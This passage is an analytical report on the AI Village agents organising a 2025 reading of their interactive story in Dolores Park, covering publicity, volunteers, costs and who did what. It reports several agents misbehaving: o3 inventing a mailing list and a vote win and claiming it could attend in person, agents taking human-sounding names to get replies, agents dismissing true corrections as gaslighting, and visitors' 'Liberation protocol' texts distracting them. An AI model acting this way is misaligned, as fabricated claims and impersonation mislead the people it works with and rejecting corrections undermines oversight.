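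Corrections can also be false, so an agent should not automatically accept every one. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a later day in the Village, describes a Claude Sonnet agent announcing that Claude Opus 4.5 had falsely claimed to have answered a blog comment. Sonnet had searched its own blog instead of Opus's, where the comment was.

In May 2026, the operators gave the agents the goal of improving their memories. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!*, the agents independently arrived at similar designs in a single day, with notes arranged in tiers and a common standard for inventories. A shared inventory of files might have helped the event's organisers with both of their problems, if someone had checked the files before listing them.

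## Finding guests and a person to run the evening

The agents had no real contacts to invite, so they depended on strangers finding the event online. They reached people mainly through the Twitter account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had set up during the charity campaign.

### Publicity

Sonnet's account had over 400 followers and more than 100 posts when AI Digest wrote its recap, some time after the reading. The staff credit Sonnet's persistence in keeping the account going through two projects. The following was still small for drawing a crowd to a park, since most followers probably lived too far away to come.

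By the Village's standards, though, 400 followers was good. A later agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was assigned to gain as many Twitter followers as it could. According to its AI-written profile, AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, it posted dozens of replies a day and went from 190 followers to 254. Twitter had probably limited how many people saw its posts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained more followers as a by-product of other work, perhaps because people were curious about the new experiment it was tweeting for.

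AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, another AI-written profile, describes Sonnet spending three computer sessions planning Twitter updates during the charity campaign before it posted anything. For the event, Sonnet acted too early at least once, when the agents produced an ambitious tweet before they had a venue, a website or a sign-up form.

The rest of the publicity did little to bring people to the park:

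- o3's Partiful invitation never got past the text-message check.
- Sonnet made a poll on Mentimeter, a website for live audience votes, but never shared it.
- A visitor suggested a mascot. Opus and Gemini both drew versions of a character called Kibo-chan, and the team used neither.
- o3 made a poster on the day of the reading. It was a solid block of yellow.
- Sonnet tweeted the link to the live stream on Twitch, a video site, on the same day.

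The poster and the Twitch link came too late to bring in many guests. According to Schiavo, the agents came back online at 6 p.m., an hour before the reading, so anyone who came because of either one must have lived nearby and decided quickly. Most guests must have heard of the event through Sonnet's earlier tweets, the Village's website or other people.

Holding the event in San Francisco probably helped more than any of these. Binksmith said on The Cognitive Revolution that the city was a good tactical choice for drawing 100 people to "some strange AI performance art thing". Many people there work on AI or follow it closely, which gave them a reason to come to an event organised by AI agents.

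While looking for a venue, the agents had come to treat being an AI as a disadvantage. Binksmith recalls that a visitor suggested nobody was replying because emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looked like spam. The agents decided to use human-sounding names, so Sonnet became Claude Sinclair and o3 became Olivia Zhao. Binksmith explains the second name by its initials, an O and a Z that looks like a 3. The other agents began calling o3 Olivia in the chat.

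When Sonnet wrote to Schiavo in June, it signed with its model name and referred to the organisers as "the AI team". A human name might have got more replies from venues, but it would have misled them and hidden from possible guests the most interesting thing about the event, that AI agents were organising it.

### The sign-up form

On 11 June, a week before the reading, the public could not use Sonnet's sign-up form. According to the AI-written summary on AI Digest's page for the goal, the agents made several forms that day and none worked for people outside the team.

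Broken links were part of the trouble. o3 kept posting web addresses with the end missing, so anyone who clicked on them got a 404 error, meaning the page could not be found. After dozens of attempts, visitors taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory.

The mistake happened because an agent that had seen a form's address in a screenshot had to retype it to pass it on. The address of a Google form contains a long string of random characters, and a single missing character would break the link. A broken link still looked like a working one, so the agent had no reason to doubt it unless it opened the link itself. Pasting avoids the problem because the computer inserts an exact copy.

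o3 didn't master the technique. After the reading on 18 June, it took more than an hour to paste a link into the chat.

Even with a correct link, members of the public could not have opened the form if its settings excluded them. The agents had Google Workspace accounts, which let an organisation restrict forms to its own members. A restricted form would have opened normally for all the agents, which may be why they could not see the fault. Sonnet had similar trouble with Google Docs permissions during the project and, according to its profile, got stuck in such long loops that Zak, one of the operators, had to intervene.

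The agents therefore needed someone outside the team to try the form. In the final days, while Sonnet was promoting the event, a person told it that the form didn't work, and Sonnet fixed it.

On Monday 16 June, with two days left, the agents thought nobody had signed up. Then Opus opened the form's responses and found eight real ones. According to the summary, people had been signing up all along.

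Three days earlier, Binksmith had correctly told the agents that the lost responses they remembered had never existed, but some of the eight people may already have signed up by then. Besides including those false responses, the agents' notes had left out some real ones. The agents may also have taken his correction to mean that the form had received no responses at all, which would explain why nobody checked it sooner.

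The eight people who had signed up were about a third of the 23 who came. The others signed up in the last two days or came without signing up.

### Three people willing to read

After the agents gave up on the mailing list, the operators told them that AI Digest would provide someone to film the event for the live stream, but that they would have to find their own person for anything else they wanted done in the park. According to Schiavo, the person who filmed was a friend of the Village's developers.

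The message also showed that the agents needed a person to present their story. They had slides and a place to present them, but none of the agents could speak to an audience. On 16 June they still had no presenter.

To find a volunteer, Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. Sonnet asked publicly on Twitter, and Schiavo offered to help before Opus had settled on a volunteer.

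Opus's emails were probably the most efficient outreach in the project. Opus sent two and got two acceptances, while the team had sent eight emails to venues without getting a room. The people Opus emailed had already decided to come, and the favour required no money and little time. Neither volunteer ended up reading, but their agreement meant that the reading did not depend entirely on Schiavo seeing a tweet. Either of them could still have changed their mind.

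Schiavo volunteered on 17 June, according to her own account. AI Digest's summary gives the date as 16 June, but her account is more reliable because it includes emails with dates and times.

### Schiavo's exchange with the agents

Schiavo was vaguely aware of the Village when she saw the tweet, but had not heard about the event. She wrote to offer help, and Sonnet answered 15 minutes later.

The reply was clear and mostly accurate. She was to arrive by 6:30 p.m. at the flat southern part of Dolores Park, near the toilets at 20th Street, for a reading from 7 to 8 p.m. She would read the story aloud, hold three audience votes and lead a short discussion. Sonnet correctly expected 20 to 25 people, although the agents had found only eight sign-ups the day before.

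Sonnet also wrote that the team had a "comprehensive facilitation guide" with step-by-step instructions. Schiavo asked for it twice but reports never receiving it.

The agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". When she didn't reply straight away, they recorded a "17 minute wait", described it as reasonable, and considered sending her an "urgent follow-up".

The seventeen-minute wait for a reply took up about a seventh of the agents' two-hour working day, and they had no other session before the evening of the event. If Schiavo did not answer before they stopped, they could not look for anyone else until an hour before the reading.

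The agents' sessions usually ran from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. San Francisco time, and Schiavo's next email arrived at 1:25 p.m.

| San Francisco time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June, 1:25 p.m. | Schiavo says she can help, and asks for the guide and whether the agents can take a call |
| 1:55 p.m. | She writes that she is free to talk at any time |
| 2:36 p.m. | She says she will be there at 6:30 the next day and is waiting for the guide |
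| 18 June, 6 p.m. | The agents come back online |
| 6:08 p.m. | She receives the slides, two posters and a QR code |
| 6:30 p.m. | She and the person filming arrive at the park |

Schiavo did not know that the agents were offline. The organiser had answered within 15 minutes and wanted to talk the same day, but then she heard nothing for more than a day. Many volunteers would have assumed the event was cancelled.

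She went anyway, without a confirmation, and brought a laptop and a Starlink satellite internet terminal because Dolores Park has very poor mobile reception. The agents had not asked for either in the part of Sonnet's email that she quotes. The slides arrived 52 minutes before the reading. Opus had tried to make a QR code for the presentation, but it used the wrong file and the code did not work.

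Binksmith remarked that the people who came to the park saw mostly the agents' successes and few of the failures behind them. Schiavo saw more of the failures than the other guests did, and made up for several of them by being persistent and arriving prepared.

### Why she helped

Schiavo writes that her main reason was curiosity. She lives in San Francisco, likes to experiment with AI, was free that evening and doesn't mind public speaking. She expected that most people would ignore the request as spam, shy away from reading to a crowd, or agree and then not turn up. She takes pride in keeping her word, which is also why she kept writing when no answer came.

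At Eleos AI Research, she had helped with the welfare evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which was one of the event's organisers.

She thought her help might be good for the agents, but says that their benefit or enjoyment wasn't why she agreed. She isn't certain that language models are, or will soon be, moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake.

More generally, Schiavo thinks that AI agents, like people, base many decisions on earlier examples. So if people and AI systems one day have to cooperate on something important, it could be useful to have cases in which a person responded kindly and sincerely to a harmless request. She adds that if people took AI agents seriously only when they made threats, agents would have an incentive to make them. She is not sure that one reading in a park has any such effect, and she calls the stakes low.

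She also wanted to learn how the models behave. Before the event she had mostly used o3 and preferred its plain style. Afterwards she was starting to like Claude, because Sonnet was the only agent that emailed her and it answered her questions. In contrast, o3 claimed that it could go to the park and read the story itself.

The phrase "PRIMARY HOPE" affected her too, although she tries hard not to think of AI systems as people. She felt dread at first, then briefly flattered, as if she alone could save the event. She thinks the agents probably didn't mean to flatter her. They had used the phrase while keeping track of their volunteers, but the Village was public, so volunteers could read what the agents wrote about them.

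Schiavo's help in 2025 was her own idea, but for a later Village event, in June 2026, the operators assigned her to the agents for a week with a budget of $1,000, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!*.

### Who came

Most of the people in the park were people Schiavo knew. She mentions Rosie Campbell, one of her bosses at Eleos, as well as her fiancé and others interested in AI safety. Campbell is the managing director of Eleos and previously worked on policy at OpenAI, including on dangerous capabilities of AI models, according to *Rosie Campbell*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

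At least one guest also followed the Village. A user named imago wrote in its chat that evening that they had attended. Another guest told Schiavo they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for the event.

Many of the guests knew Schiavo. She may have brought them, or they may have come because they heard that she was reading. If so, much of the audience came because the agents persuaded one well-connected person. But people who work on AI safety in San Francisco often know each other and follow the same accounts, so some of her acquaintances could have seen Sonnet's tweets themselves. Schiavo does not say that she invited anyone. The eight sign-ups that Opus found on 16 June came before she had heard of the event, so at least some people responded without her.

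The agents can fairly claim to have persuaded Schiavo, the two people who agreed to read, and probably most of the eight who signed up early. It is impossible to tell whether the remaining guests came because of the agents' publicity, because they knew Schiavo, or because they already followed the Village.

On either explanation, the audience consisted largely of people who were already interested in AI. They could come out of curiosity about an event organised by AI agents, which had little to do with the quality of the story or the invitation. The turnout is therefore weak evidence that the agents could have drawn a crowd to an ordinary reading, or persuaded people with no interest in AI to attend. Even the guest from Austin probably came to see the experiment, since people rarely fly to another city for a one-hour reading by unknown authors.

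## The reading in Dolores Park and the picnic after it

The agents made their last preparations on 18 June, the day of the event. According to AI Digest's recap, Gemini checked the team's funds and found that it had no money, then started to look up the weather but gave up. Opus found that the weather was pleasant and drafted backup plans. Both agents looked for predictions of how many people would come. AI Digest summarises Gemini's result as "21% of 100 people", which could mean 21 guests or a 21% chance of reaching the target of 100.

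### Setting up

At the reading in the park, Schiavo used her own laptop for the slides and her own Starlink terminal for the internet connection. The person AI Digest sent filmed for the Twitch stream, and Schiavo used her AirPods as a microphone so viewers could hear her.

If the agents had provided a working QR code, guests could have opened the slides on their phones, although the poor reception might have stopped many of them. Most people presumably followed the story by listening.

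The agents followed the evening from their own computers, through the stream and the group chat. At the first vote, Schiavo counted the hands for each option and stated the numbers clearly so that the stream would capture them for the agents. This may not have worked, because the agents could not hear. An agent that opened the stream would have seen only still pictures of people in a park.

The chat worked better because Schiavo could type questions there and the agents could answer them. She first asked whether they should start at 7:05 instead of 7:00. The agents agreed, and she began reading at 7:05.

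### The story and its three votes

*Resonance* takes place in a city of the same name, after a "Great Resonance Event". The main character, Elian, can control an energy called flux, which makes Elian an enemy of the state. Elian discovers that the regulators are hiding large-scale inequality and that the government harvests flux from its citizens.

Schiavo found the plot very familiar from the dystopian novels American teenagers have read for the past twenty years. She also recognised the moralising and optimism typical of language models. At one point Elian questions whether "efficiency without compassion truly serves the greater good".

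GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of the text in May. According to AI Digest's AI-written profile *Claude Opus 4*, Opus added narrative for the second branch point soon after it arrived. Opus also made a hexagonal graphic for the option "CONCEAL" because Gemini's browser kept crashing.

At each branch point the audience chose between two paths. Schiavo's account and the AI-written summary on AI Digest's page for the event goal agree on the first and third votes but not on the second.

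| Vote | The choice | Result according to Schiavo | Result according to AI Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whether Elian hides the power | Elian hides it | "CONCEAL" |
| Second | Bring Elian's friend Maya into the rebellion, or give up and join the authorities | Join the authorities | "TRUST MAYA" |
| Third | Reset the grid, or awaken everyone's sensitivity to flux | Awaken everyone (unanimous) | "IGNITE" |

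In the ending the audience chose, the citizens gain power of their own and force the city government to become more transparent.

Schiavo is probably right about the second vote. She read the options aloud, carried out the audience's choice, and wrote her account less than two weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the summary, joined the Village more than three months after the reading. Schiavo's description of the next part of the story also fits her version of the vote, since someone who had joined the authorities would be well placed to find out what the regulators were hiding.

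The summary deserves some weight because it gets the other two votes right and uses what look like the agents' own labels for the options. But a model could easily have inferred from the rebellious ending that the audience chose rebellion at the second vote too. A recording of the stream would show what the audience chose.

### The branch that made no sense

After the first vote, Schiavo moved to the slide the audience had chosen and found that the story no longer made sense. According to AI Digest's page, the slide was missing some content. The agents had given her a read-only copy of the slides, so she asked them in the chat to fix the problem. After some fiddling, they edited the presentation while the audience waited, and she carried on.

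AI Digest credits Opus with the correction, both in the recap and on the goal page. Schiavo remembers Sonnet helping the most with the plot hole. The two accounts could both be true if Sonnet answered her in the chat while Opus rewrote the slide.

None of these accounts gives the length of the wait, but it must have been fairly short. A guest was describing the pizza in the chat at 7:52 p.m., so the reading, the three votes, the repair and the attempt to order food all happened within 47 minutes. A week earlier, the agents had needed dozens of attempts to share a working link. This task suited them much better because they had to write a few sentences for a story they knew and put them in a file they could already open.

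The agents had also caused the problem themselves. Three votes with two options each give at most eight routes through the story, and an agent that clicked through all of them beforehand would probably have noticed the gap. Schiavo mentions several other dead ends in the slides and an odd choice of colours. A human presenter could have got past any of the dead ends by making up a linking sentence, so Schiavo could probably have continued the reading even if the agents had not answered.

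One guest suggested to Schiavo that the agents would have avoided some of the plot problems if they had written the story as plain text or as JSON, a structured text format that programs can easily read, and she agreed. The suggestion makes sense because an agent viewing a presentation sees a picture of one slide at a time and has to click to see where each choice leads, whereas it could read all the branches together in a text file. Sonnet created this difficulty when it moved the story from the chat into Google Slides.

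### How many people came

Schiavo mentions "20-odd" people in one place and "25 or so" in another, which is consistent with AI Digest's figures of 23 in its recap and about 25 on its goal page.

The figures may not conflict. If the 23 were guests, then Schiavo and the person filming bring the total to 25. Two careful counts could also differ if people joined or left between them. The recap's exact number suggests that someone counted, but AI Digest does not say who. Schiavo's spoken tally at the first vote would be a good check, although some people may not have voted.

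Either figure is only about a quarter of the 100 people in the goal.

### The pizza

When the story ended, Schiavo asked in the chat what to do next. According to AI Digest's recap, a visitor in the chat suggested that the agents order food for the participants. Schiavo remembers the agents deciding that she should have some food as thanks for her work. Both accounts could be true if the visitor suggested the food and the agents agreed.

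Schiavo asked for cheese pizza because it is easy to find, order and share. She doubted the request would lead to anything but wanted to see what the agents would do. Opus then tried one food delivery website after another but failed to place an order without a credit card.

Meanwhile, a man in sports clothes walked over. He said his running group had bought far too much cheese pizza for its annual picnic, and he offered them some. Schiavo accepted, and the man came back with three boxes from Costco.

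The agents did nothing that led the runners to offer the pizza. Their only action was an order that never went through. The runners had bought the pizzas for their own picnic and ate less than expected. AI Digest's staff write that the group was sitting out of earshot and had no connection with the event. The guest imago told Opus in the chat that Opus had not ordered anything and that none of the guests had gone out for pizza.

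At most, the agents can take credit for bringing a group of people to that part of the park, where the runners noticed them. The runners would have been just as likely to give the leftovers to a birthday party in the same spot.

Still, imago wrote that they "were all pretty spooked" by the timing, and Schiavo, who says she has no patience for cosmic coincidences, called it a little too perfect. She joked that an agent might have sent the runners away with fake emergency calls from their spouses. This was never a serious possibility, because the agents had spent weeks failing to get access to a telephone.

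The coincidence is also less surprising than it seems. Groups often picnic in Dolores Park on summer evenings and buy more food than they need. Cheese pizza is one of the most common foods they bring, which is partly why Schiavo chose it.

There were probably three pizzas. Schiavo, who dealt directly with the man who brought them, describes three boxes, and AI Digest's recap also mentions three. imago's message, written within minutes of the event, mentions two, as does the goal page, presumably because its summary drew on that message. imago may have seen only two of the boxes.

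The failed order is weak evidence about how well the agents could buy things online, because they had no way to pay. It is better evidence about their judgment. Binksmith had told the team in May that it had no credit card, and Gemini had found earlier that day that it had no money. Opus could have asked a guest or a viewer to place the order, as Sonnet had asked the operators to make a phone call, but it kept trying new websites. Schiavo later suggested giving Claude a prepaid card "just to see what happens".

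### The survey and the offer of cake

After the reading, the agents sent out a feedback survey with questions about how satisfied people were with the story and which flavours of cake they preferred. The agents had decided in the chat to hold a second event on a Sunday, with cake.

The survey had received 13 responses by 19 June, according to the AI-written summary on AI Digest's page for the following week. If all 13 came from people in the park, more than half of the audience there replied, but people who watched online may have answered too.

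The agents used the responses to decide who should lead the team. Nine of the 13 favoured rotating the leadership. The vote that o3 wrongly claimed to have won had the same numbers, so it was probably a question in this survey. o3 then drew up a calendar that put Sonnet in charge from 24 to 29 June, followed by Opus, Gemini and o3 for a week each.

The picnic was planned for Sunday 29 June, from 2 to 4 p.m., in Dolores Park, with another stream on Twitch. Schiavo did not want to trust Claude with her credit card, so she offered to buy a cake, plates and cutlery herself if the agents decided to go ahead. She also offered $100 for other supplies, and Eleos offered $250. In return, she asked the agents for a shopping list by the evening of Friday 27 June.

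This arrangement removed the obstacle that had stopped the pizza order, because the agents only had to write down what they wanted and a person with money would buy it. Schiavo thought the list might include something absurd and leave out napkins, in which case she would skip the absurd item and bring napkins anyway. She also promised readers that there would at least be cake, so the picnic could have gone ahead even if the agents contributed nothing further.

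### What became of the picnic

When Schiavo published her account in the week before the picnic, she was still waiting to learn what the agents wanted. That same week, the agents ran into a problem they had faced before. By 24 June they were trying to get a park permit, but they needed a password for ActiveNet, the booking system. Their request to the operators' help desk went unanswered for more than 24 hours.

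Binksmith had told the agents to hold the first event without a permit, so they might not have needed one for the picnic either. They evidently did not apply that instruction to the picnic. On 25 June, with the booking stalled and four days left, they turned to planning a small piece of software.

The operators gave the agents a new goal the next day. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, each agent had to open an online shop and try to make more profit than the others. Schiavo's deadline for the shopping list fell on the second day of this competition. That day, visitors gave the agents invented market reports, including one about a 225% rise in squirrel merchandise, and the agents believed them. The page does not mention a shopping list or a picnic.

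It is uncertain whether the picnic took place. AI Digest's recap mentions "an encore picnic!" but gives no details, and AI Digest's timeline has no entry for a picnic. The staff may also have written the recap before 29 June. It mentions that the agents had moved on to the shop competition, which began on 26 June, and it dates their choice of the story goal to the previous month. They made that choice in May, so, taken literally, the recap dates from the last days of June.

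If people did meet that Sunday, the agents may not have been running. They normally worked on weekdays, and the page for the shop competition skips from Friday 27 June to Monday 30 June. To take part on a Sunday afternoon, they would have needed a special session like the one on the evening of the reading. There appears to be no published account of who came, who bought the cake, whether anyone spent the $350, or whether the agents sent a list.

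## Which parts the agents did and which parts people did

People helped with most parts of the June reading. The event depended on some help that took only a minute, while other help lasted a whole evening and made little difference. The table divides the event into 13 tasks. "Started by" names whoever first proposed or began a task, and "Finished by" names whoever produced what the guests saw or used.

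| Task | Started by | Finished by | Help it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone on Twitter; Binksmith passed it on | The agents, who added their story | Operators discouraged a story on its own |
| Story and slides | Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Sonnet and Opus | None with the writing |
| Venue | o3 | o3, which picked Dolores Park | Operators told the agents to use a park |
| Date | The agents | The agents | Operators ran the agents that evening |
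| Publicity | Sonnet | Sonnet | None known, though word of mouth may have helped |
| Sign-up form | Sonnet | Sonnet | Visitors taught the agents to paste links; a person reported a fault |
| Finding a facilitator | Opus, by email | Sonnet, on Twitter | Operators told the agents they would need one |
| Reading and votes | Schiavo | Schiavo | The agents' slides and instructions |
| Filming | AI Digest | A friend of the developers | None from the agents |
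| Equipment | Schiavo | Schiavo | None from the agents |
| Live correction | Schiavo, who noticed the gap | Opus, according to AI Digest | Schiavo described the problem in the chat |
| Food | A visitor in the chat | A running group, by chance | Opus could not pay for an order |
| Survey | The agents | The agents | None known |

The agents finished the tasks that only required typing into accounts they already had. In Dolores Park, people did everything except correct the slides. The work was divided this way because the agents had no tools for physical tasks, such as carrying a laptop to the park.

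People's help with the venue, the links and the facilitator is better evidence of the agents' limits, because none of it required a body. An agent could have proposed a park, tested its own links, or pointed out that the slides needed a reader, but in the published accounts a person did each of these first.

### Removing one contribution at a time

The tasks in the table differ too much in importance for the number of rows to show who contributed more. A better test of a contribution is whether people would still have gathered on 18 June to hear the story without it, if everything else had stayed the same. The answers are judgments, since the event happened only once. The test also underrates anyone who did an essential job that someone else would otherwise have done.

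Without the suggestion of a public event, the agents would probably have written an interactive story and published it online. The suggestion gave them a goal but did not help them achieve it. The operators set the goal for most Village projects, so this contribution was not unique to the reading.

The event depended more on the instruction to use a park than on any other help from people. After about 20 working days, the agents still had no venue. Without the instruction, they might have moved the reading to the afternoon and used the Oakland library's free room, or thought of a park themselves. The goal had no deadline, so they could have held some event later in the summer, but a reading on 18 June would have been very unlikely.

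The picnic that the agents planned afterwards is the closest thing to a test of what they would have done without the instruction. They had a park in mind, a date, a volunteer and an offer of money, but they stalled over a permit. They could easily have stalled in the same way if they had thought of Dolores Park by themselves in June. The comparison is imperfect because the operators soon announced a new goal, and without it the agents might have returned to the permit.

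The hours that people put in are a poor guide to how much the event depended on them. Binksmith's instruction about the park was a single chat message. Schiavo spent an evening on the event after preparing over two days, yet her part was easier to replace.

The effect of Binksmith's message of 13 June, which told the agents that their lost sign-ups had never existed, is harder to judge. People could still have come without it, since Sonnet had been tweeting and the eight sign-ups that Opus found on 16 June did not come from the false mailing list. But the agents had only two sessions left before the evening of the reading, which they used to find the sign-ups, email two possible readers and ask for help on Twitter. If they had spent that time searching for the list, some guests would probably have arrived at a park with nobody ready to read.

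A correction also helps only if the agents accept it. Kozobarich describes how agents in the Village spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, the agents took the correction for gaslighting. They treated the logs of their searches and discussions as evidence that the document was real. One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group had chosen to "trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

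Kozobarich does not name the document. It was probably not the mailing list, since the agents spent four days on that search before giving up. Her case still shows that the June correction could have failed even though it was true and came from someone with authority.

The event did not depend on Schiavo's presence, because two other people had agreed to read. But her equipment mattered, because the agents sent the slides at 6:08 p.m. and reception in the park was very poor. A volunteer who brought only a phone might have had no story to read and no way to ask the agents about the missing text. The audience would probably have been smaller too, since she knew most of the people who came. Without her, the event would most likely have been a shorter and more confused reading for perhaps ten people.

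The filming mattered least to the gathering, because the guests would have heard the same story without it, though people watching online would have missed the reading. The operators' offer to film saved the agents from having to find a second volunteer.

The operators also started the agents at 6 p.m. on the day of the reading, instead of running them around midday as usual. On their usual hours, the agents could have sent the slides earlier, which would have helped Schiavo, but they could not have repaired the story in front of the audience.

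The sign-up form was less important than the time spent on it suggests. Schiavo answered a tweet and did not need the form, and guests could walk into a public park without registering. Still, if nobody had taught the agents to paste links or told Sonnet about the fault, fewer people might have signed up, and Opus might have had nobody to email.

By this test, the agents were also necessary. Schiavo and her friends could have arranged a reading in a park within a day, but they had no reason to. The agents wrote the story, and people came because agents were organising the event. Sonnet was the hardest agent to do without, because it ran the Twitter account, made the form and found Schiavo. The event might have gone better without o3, since the other agents could have chosen a park just as easily and would not have had to look for a list that o3 had invented.

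### Visitors who distracted the agents

Some people made the event less likely by distracting the agents. AI Digest writes that visitors spread a "Liberation protocol", asked for emails about budgies and encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats. According to the AI-written summary on AI Digest's page for the goal, the agents lost hours to visitors who posted philosophical texts about "AI consciousness liberation" on GitHub, a website for sharing code. These texts were probably the "Liberation protocol".

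The agents were easy to interrupt because visitors' messages reached them in the same prompt as messages from operators and other agents. If an agent had ignored all visitors, it would also have missed their advice about links and their warning about the form. It had to judge each request, and these models often judged badly. They also tended to be eager to help, which made a polite request for an email about budgies hard to turn down.

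The sources don't record how many hours the agents lost to the distraction or on which days. Two hours would equal a full session, and the agents had only seven sessions from the choice of the park to the reading. Whether the distraction did serious damage therefore depends on when it happened, since an hour lost in May might only have taken time from a hopeless search for a room.

Other suggestions were well meant but used up time. One visitor proposed the mascot that never appeared at the event, and another got Opus to try to order food, though it had no payment card. A visitor also suggested that the agents keep personal diaries, and at least o3 did. AI Digest's staff consider the diaries neutral, because they might have supported the agents' long-term memory or just distracted them from their goal.

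Overall, the visitors probably helped the June event a little. Their lesson about pasting links and the report about the form addressed real faults. Their most generous offer, to phone the library, led to no booking, and their corrections about the mailing list did not stop the search. The visitors' interruptions took up a few hours, but the agents lost much more time to their own mistakes, including four working days on the mailing list.

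The interruptions continued after the reading. The following week, a user promoting an esoteric productivity framework almost got the agents to abandon their normal behaviour, according to AI Digest's timeline.

According to Binksmith, when the operators closed the chat to the public in August 2025, they became confident that any strategy the agents followed was the agents' own. Nobody could be confident of that in June 2025, because any idea the agents acted on might have come from a visitor, an operator or a stranger on Twitter. The idea for the event itself came from one of these people.

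### Did Schiavo's work count as the agents' success?

Human organisers seldom do everything at their own events. They ask one person to speak and another to bring a projector, and people still say they organised the event. On this view, the agents deserve credit for what Schiavo did because they asked for help and she came.

Schiavo learned of the reading from Sonnet's tweet, and she did what Sonnet asked her to do by email. Opus had also found two other volunteers.

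It does not support giving the agents credit for everything she did. They never asked her to bring an internet connection, did not send the guide they had promised, and left three of her emails unanswered until the following evening. They still deserve credit for recruiting her, but she made up for a mistake in their planning when she brought a connection unasked.

Asking people for physical help is also harder than it may seem. Kozobarich describes what happened when the operators gave agents a tool for calling on people to do tasks in the physical world, and encouraged them to think of uses for it:

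1. Opus 4 proposed a collective artwork large enough for a satellite to see.
2. Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt, a game in which people look for a list of things or places.
3. The agents praised each other's suggestions and kept adding to them. The plan grew to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and activities timed across 24 time zones.
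4. o3 began a flowchart for handling the data that participants would send in.

All this took five minutes, and the project failed because it had become too complicated. Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense by itself, since a scavenger hunt needs locations and locations may need records. The project was called "Global Data Mosaic" and took place during the Village's break in August 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline. The agents could not share a working form for two days, until a person found the right address, according to the same timeline.

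Opus, Gemini and o3 had all worked on the June reading. For that event, the agents asked volunteers to come to a named park, read for an hour and count some votes, a request small enough for one person to accept. The agents deserve credit for keeping it that simple, but by the time they asked, the operators had decided what kind of place to use and promised that someone would film. In August, the agents could reach people but nobody limited their plan, and they produced nothing that a person could easily do.

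It is largely fair to say that the operators removed the June event's hardest obstacle, which was finding a venue. The agents spent most of the project on this problem and had not solved it when Binksmith ended the search. A less generous view of the event would also credit its goodwill to an audience curious about AI.

However, the operators supplied only the decision to stop looking for a room, since Dolores Park was already open to anyone, including groups with no money. A human organiser with no budget would probably have considered a park within a day or two. AI Digest's staff similarly write that the project showed a tension between persistence and adaptability, and that people also find it hard to know when to change course. The agents' biggest weakness here was planning, which better access to websites or telephones would have only partly corrected.

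There is also good evidence for the goodwill. The agents emailed venues and got no room, but both people Opus asked to read at the event agreed. The agents' writing presumably did not improve much between these messages, so the recipients' interest in the event must explain part of the difference. The requests themselves may explain the rest, since a library cannot lend a room after closing time even if its staff are interested in AI.

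An audience that comes out of goodwill still counts, as it does when a well-known author fills a bookshop with readers who already like the author. But the agents' appeal came from novelty, which fades. People who came to see whether AI agents could hold an event had found out by 8 p.m., and they would have less reason to come to the tenth one.

The two views are therefore right about different parts of the project. The agents recruited people competently once the operators' decision gave them a place to invite people to, but they did not show in June 2025 that they could turn an open-ended goal into a plan small enough to carry out.

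### Cost per guest

Twenty-three guests came, against a goal of 100. The four agents worked a total of 192 to 208 agent-hours, or roughly eight to nine per guest. The lower total is based on the 48 hours of running time listed in AI Digest's timeline, and the higher one on two hours a day for 26 days.

The agents spent their time unevenly, which an average of nine hours doesn't show. The division below is based on the dates in AI Digest's recap and counts four whole days for the mailing list search, although the agents also worked on the sign-up form during those days.

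| Period | Working days | Agent-hours | Agent-hours per guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the park instruction | 19 | 152 | 6.6 |
| Search for the mailing list | 4 | 32 | 1.4 |
| Remaining days, including the reading | 3 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Whole project | 26 | 208 | 9.0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the time passed before the agents had a venue. They spent some of that time writing the story, but GPT-4.1 produced the first version within hours. Finding the facilitator, preparing the slides and running the event took roughly one agent-hour per guest.

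Most of the work would have been the same for a larger audience. If 100 people had come, the work would have taken about two agent-hours per attendee instead of nine, even if the agents had worked no faster. The figure of nine would therefore be a poor predictor of the agent-hours per attendee for another project.

The models were fairly cheap to run. At Binksmith's figure of about $3,000 a month in mid-2025, 26 working days would have cost about $3,600, or a little over $155 per guest. This leaves out the salaries of the staff who watched and corrected the agents, and the unpaid time of Schiavo and the other volunteers. It is also a lot for a free reading in a park, which a person with some experience could probably have arranged in a few days, spent mostly on publicity.

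An agent-hour is also different from an hour of human work, because an agent can write a chapter in a minute and then spend an hour failing to paste a link. Total agent-hours are useful for checking the scale of the project, but they are a poor measure of what an agent could do in an hour on a task that suited it.

### The claim to be first

AI Digest's staff call the reading "the first ever AI-organised event". They published the same account in their newsletter under the title *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, and in the subtitle they credit four agents with bringing 23 people together in a park.

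In the recap, the staff say the agents created the story, slides, sign-up form and website, recruited a presenter, announced the date and time, promoted the stream, and sent the survey. The evidence supports this, though the agents had help with the form. The list does not include the venue, and further down the staff say they asked the agents to stop searching for one and pick a park.

The staff do not define "AI-organised", and whether the headline is fair depends on what it means. The reading qualifies if the term means that AI agents did most of the organising work, but not if it means that they made all the important decisions, because the operators had already made the one that everything else depended on.

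The claim that the reading was the "first" is even harder to check. The staff do not mention searching for earlier events, and anyone who had used an AI system to plan a party before June 2025 would have had little reason to announce it. GatherMind's *Our AI threw its own party*, an undated marketing page, makes a similar claim about a company party in San Francisco with 20 guests, but gives no independent evidence. It is safest to call the reading an early and unusually well-documented event for which AI agents did much of the organising.

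Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded in its summary on the goal page that the agents "can handle genuinely complex multi-week projects" but have trouble with basic operations that need precision. The broken links and the form support the second claim. The first is doubtful, because an operator ended the venue search, which was the longest part of the project. Persistence is only part of handling a project, but the agents did keep working towards one goal for weeks, which was notable in mid-2025.

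### How researchers classified the Village

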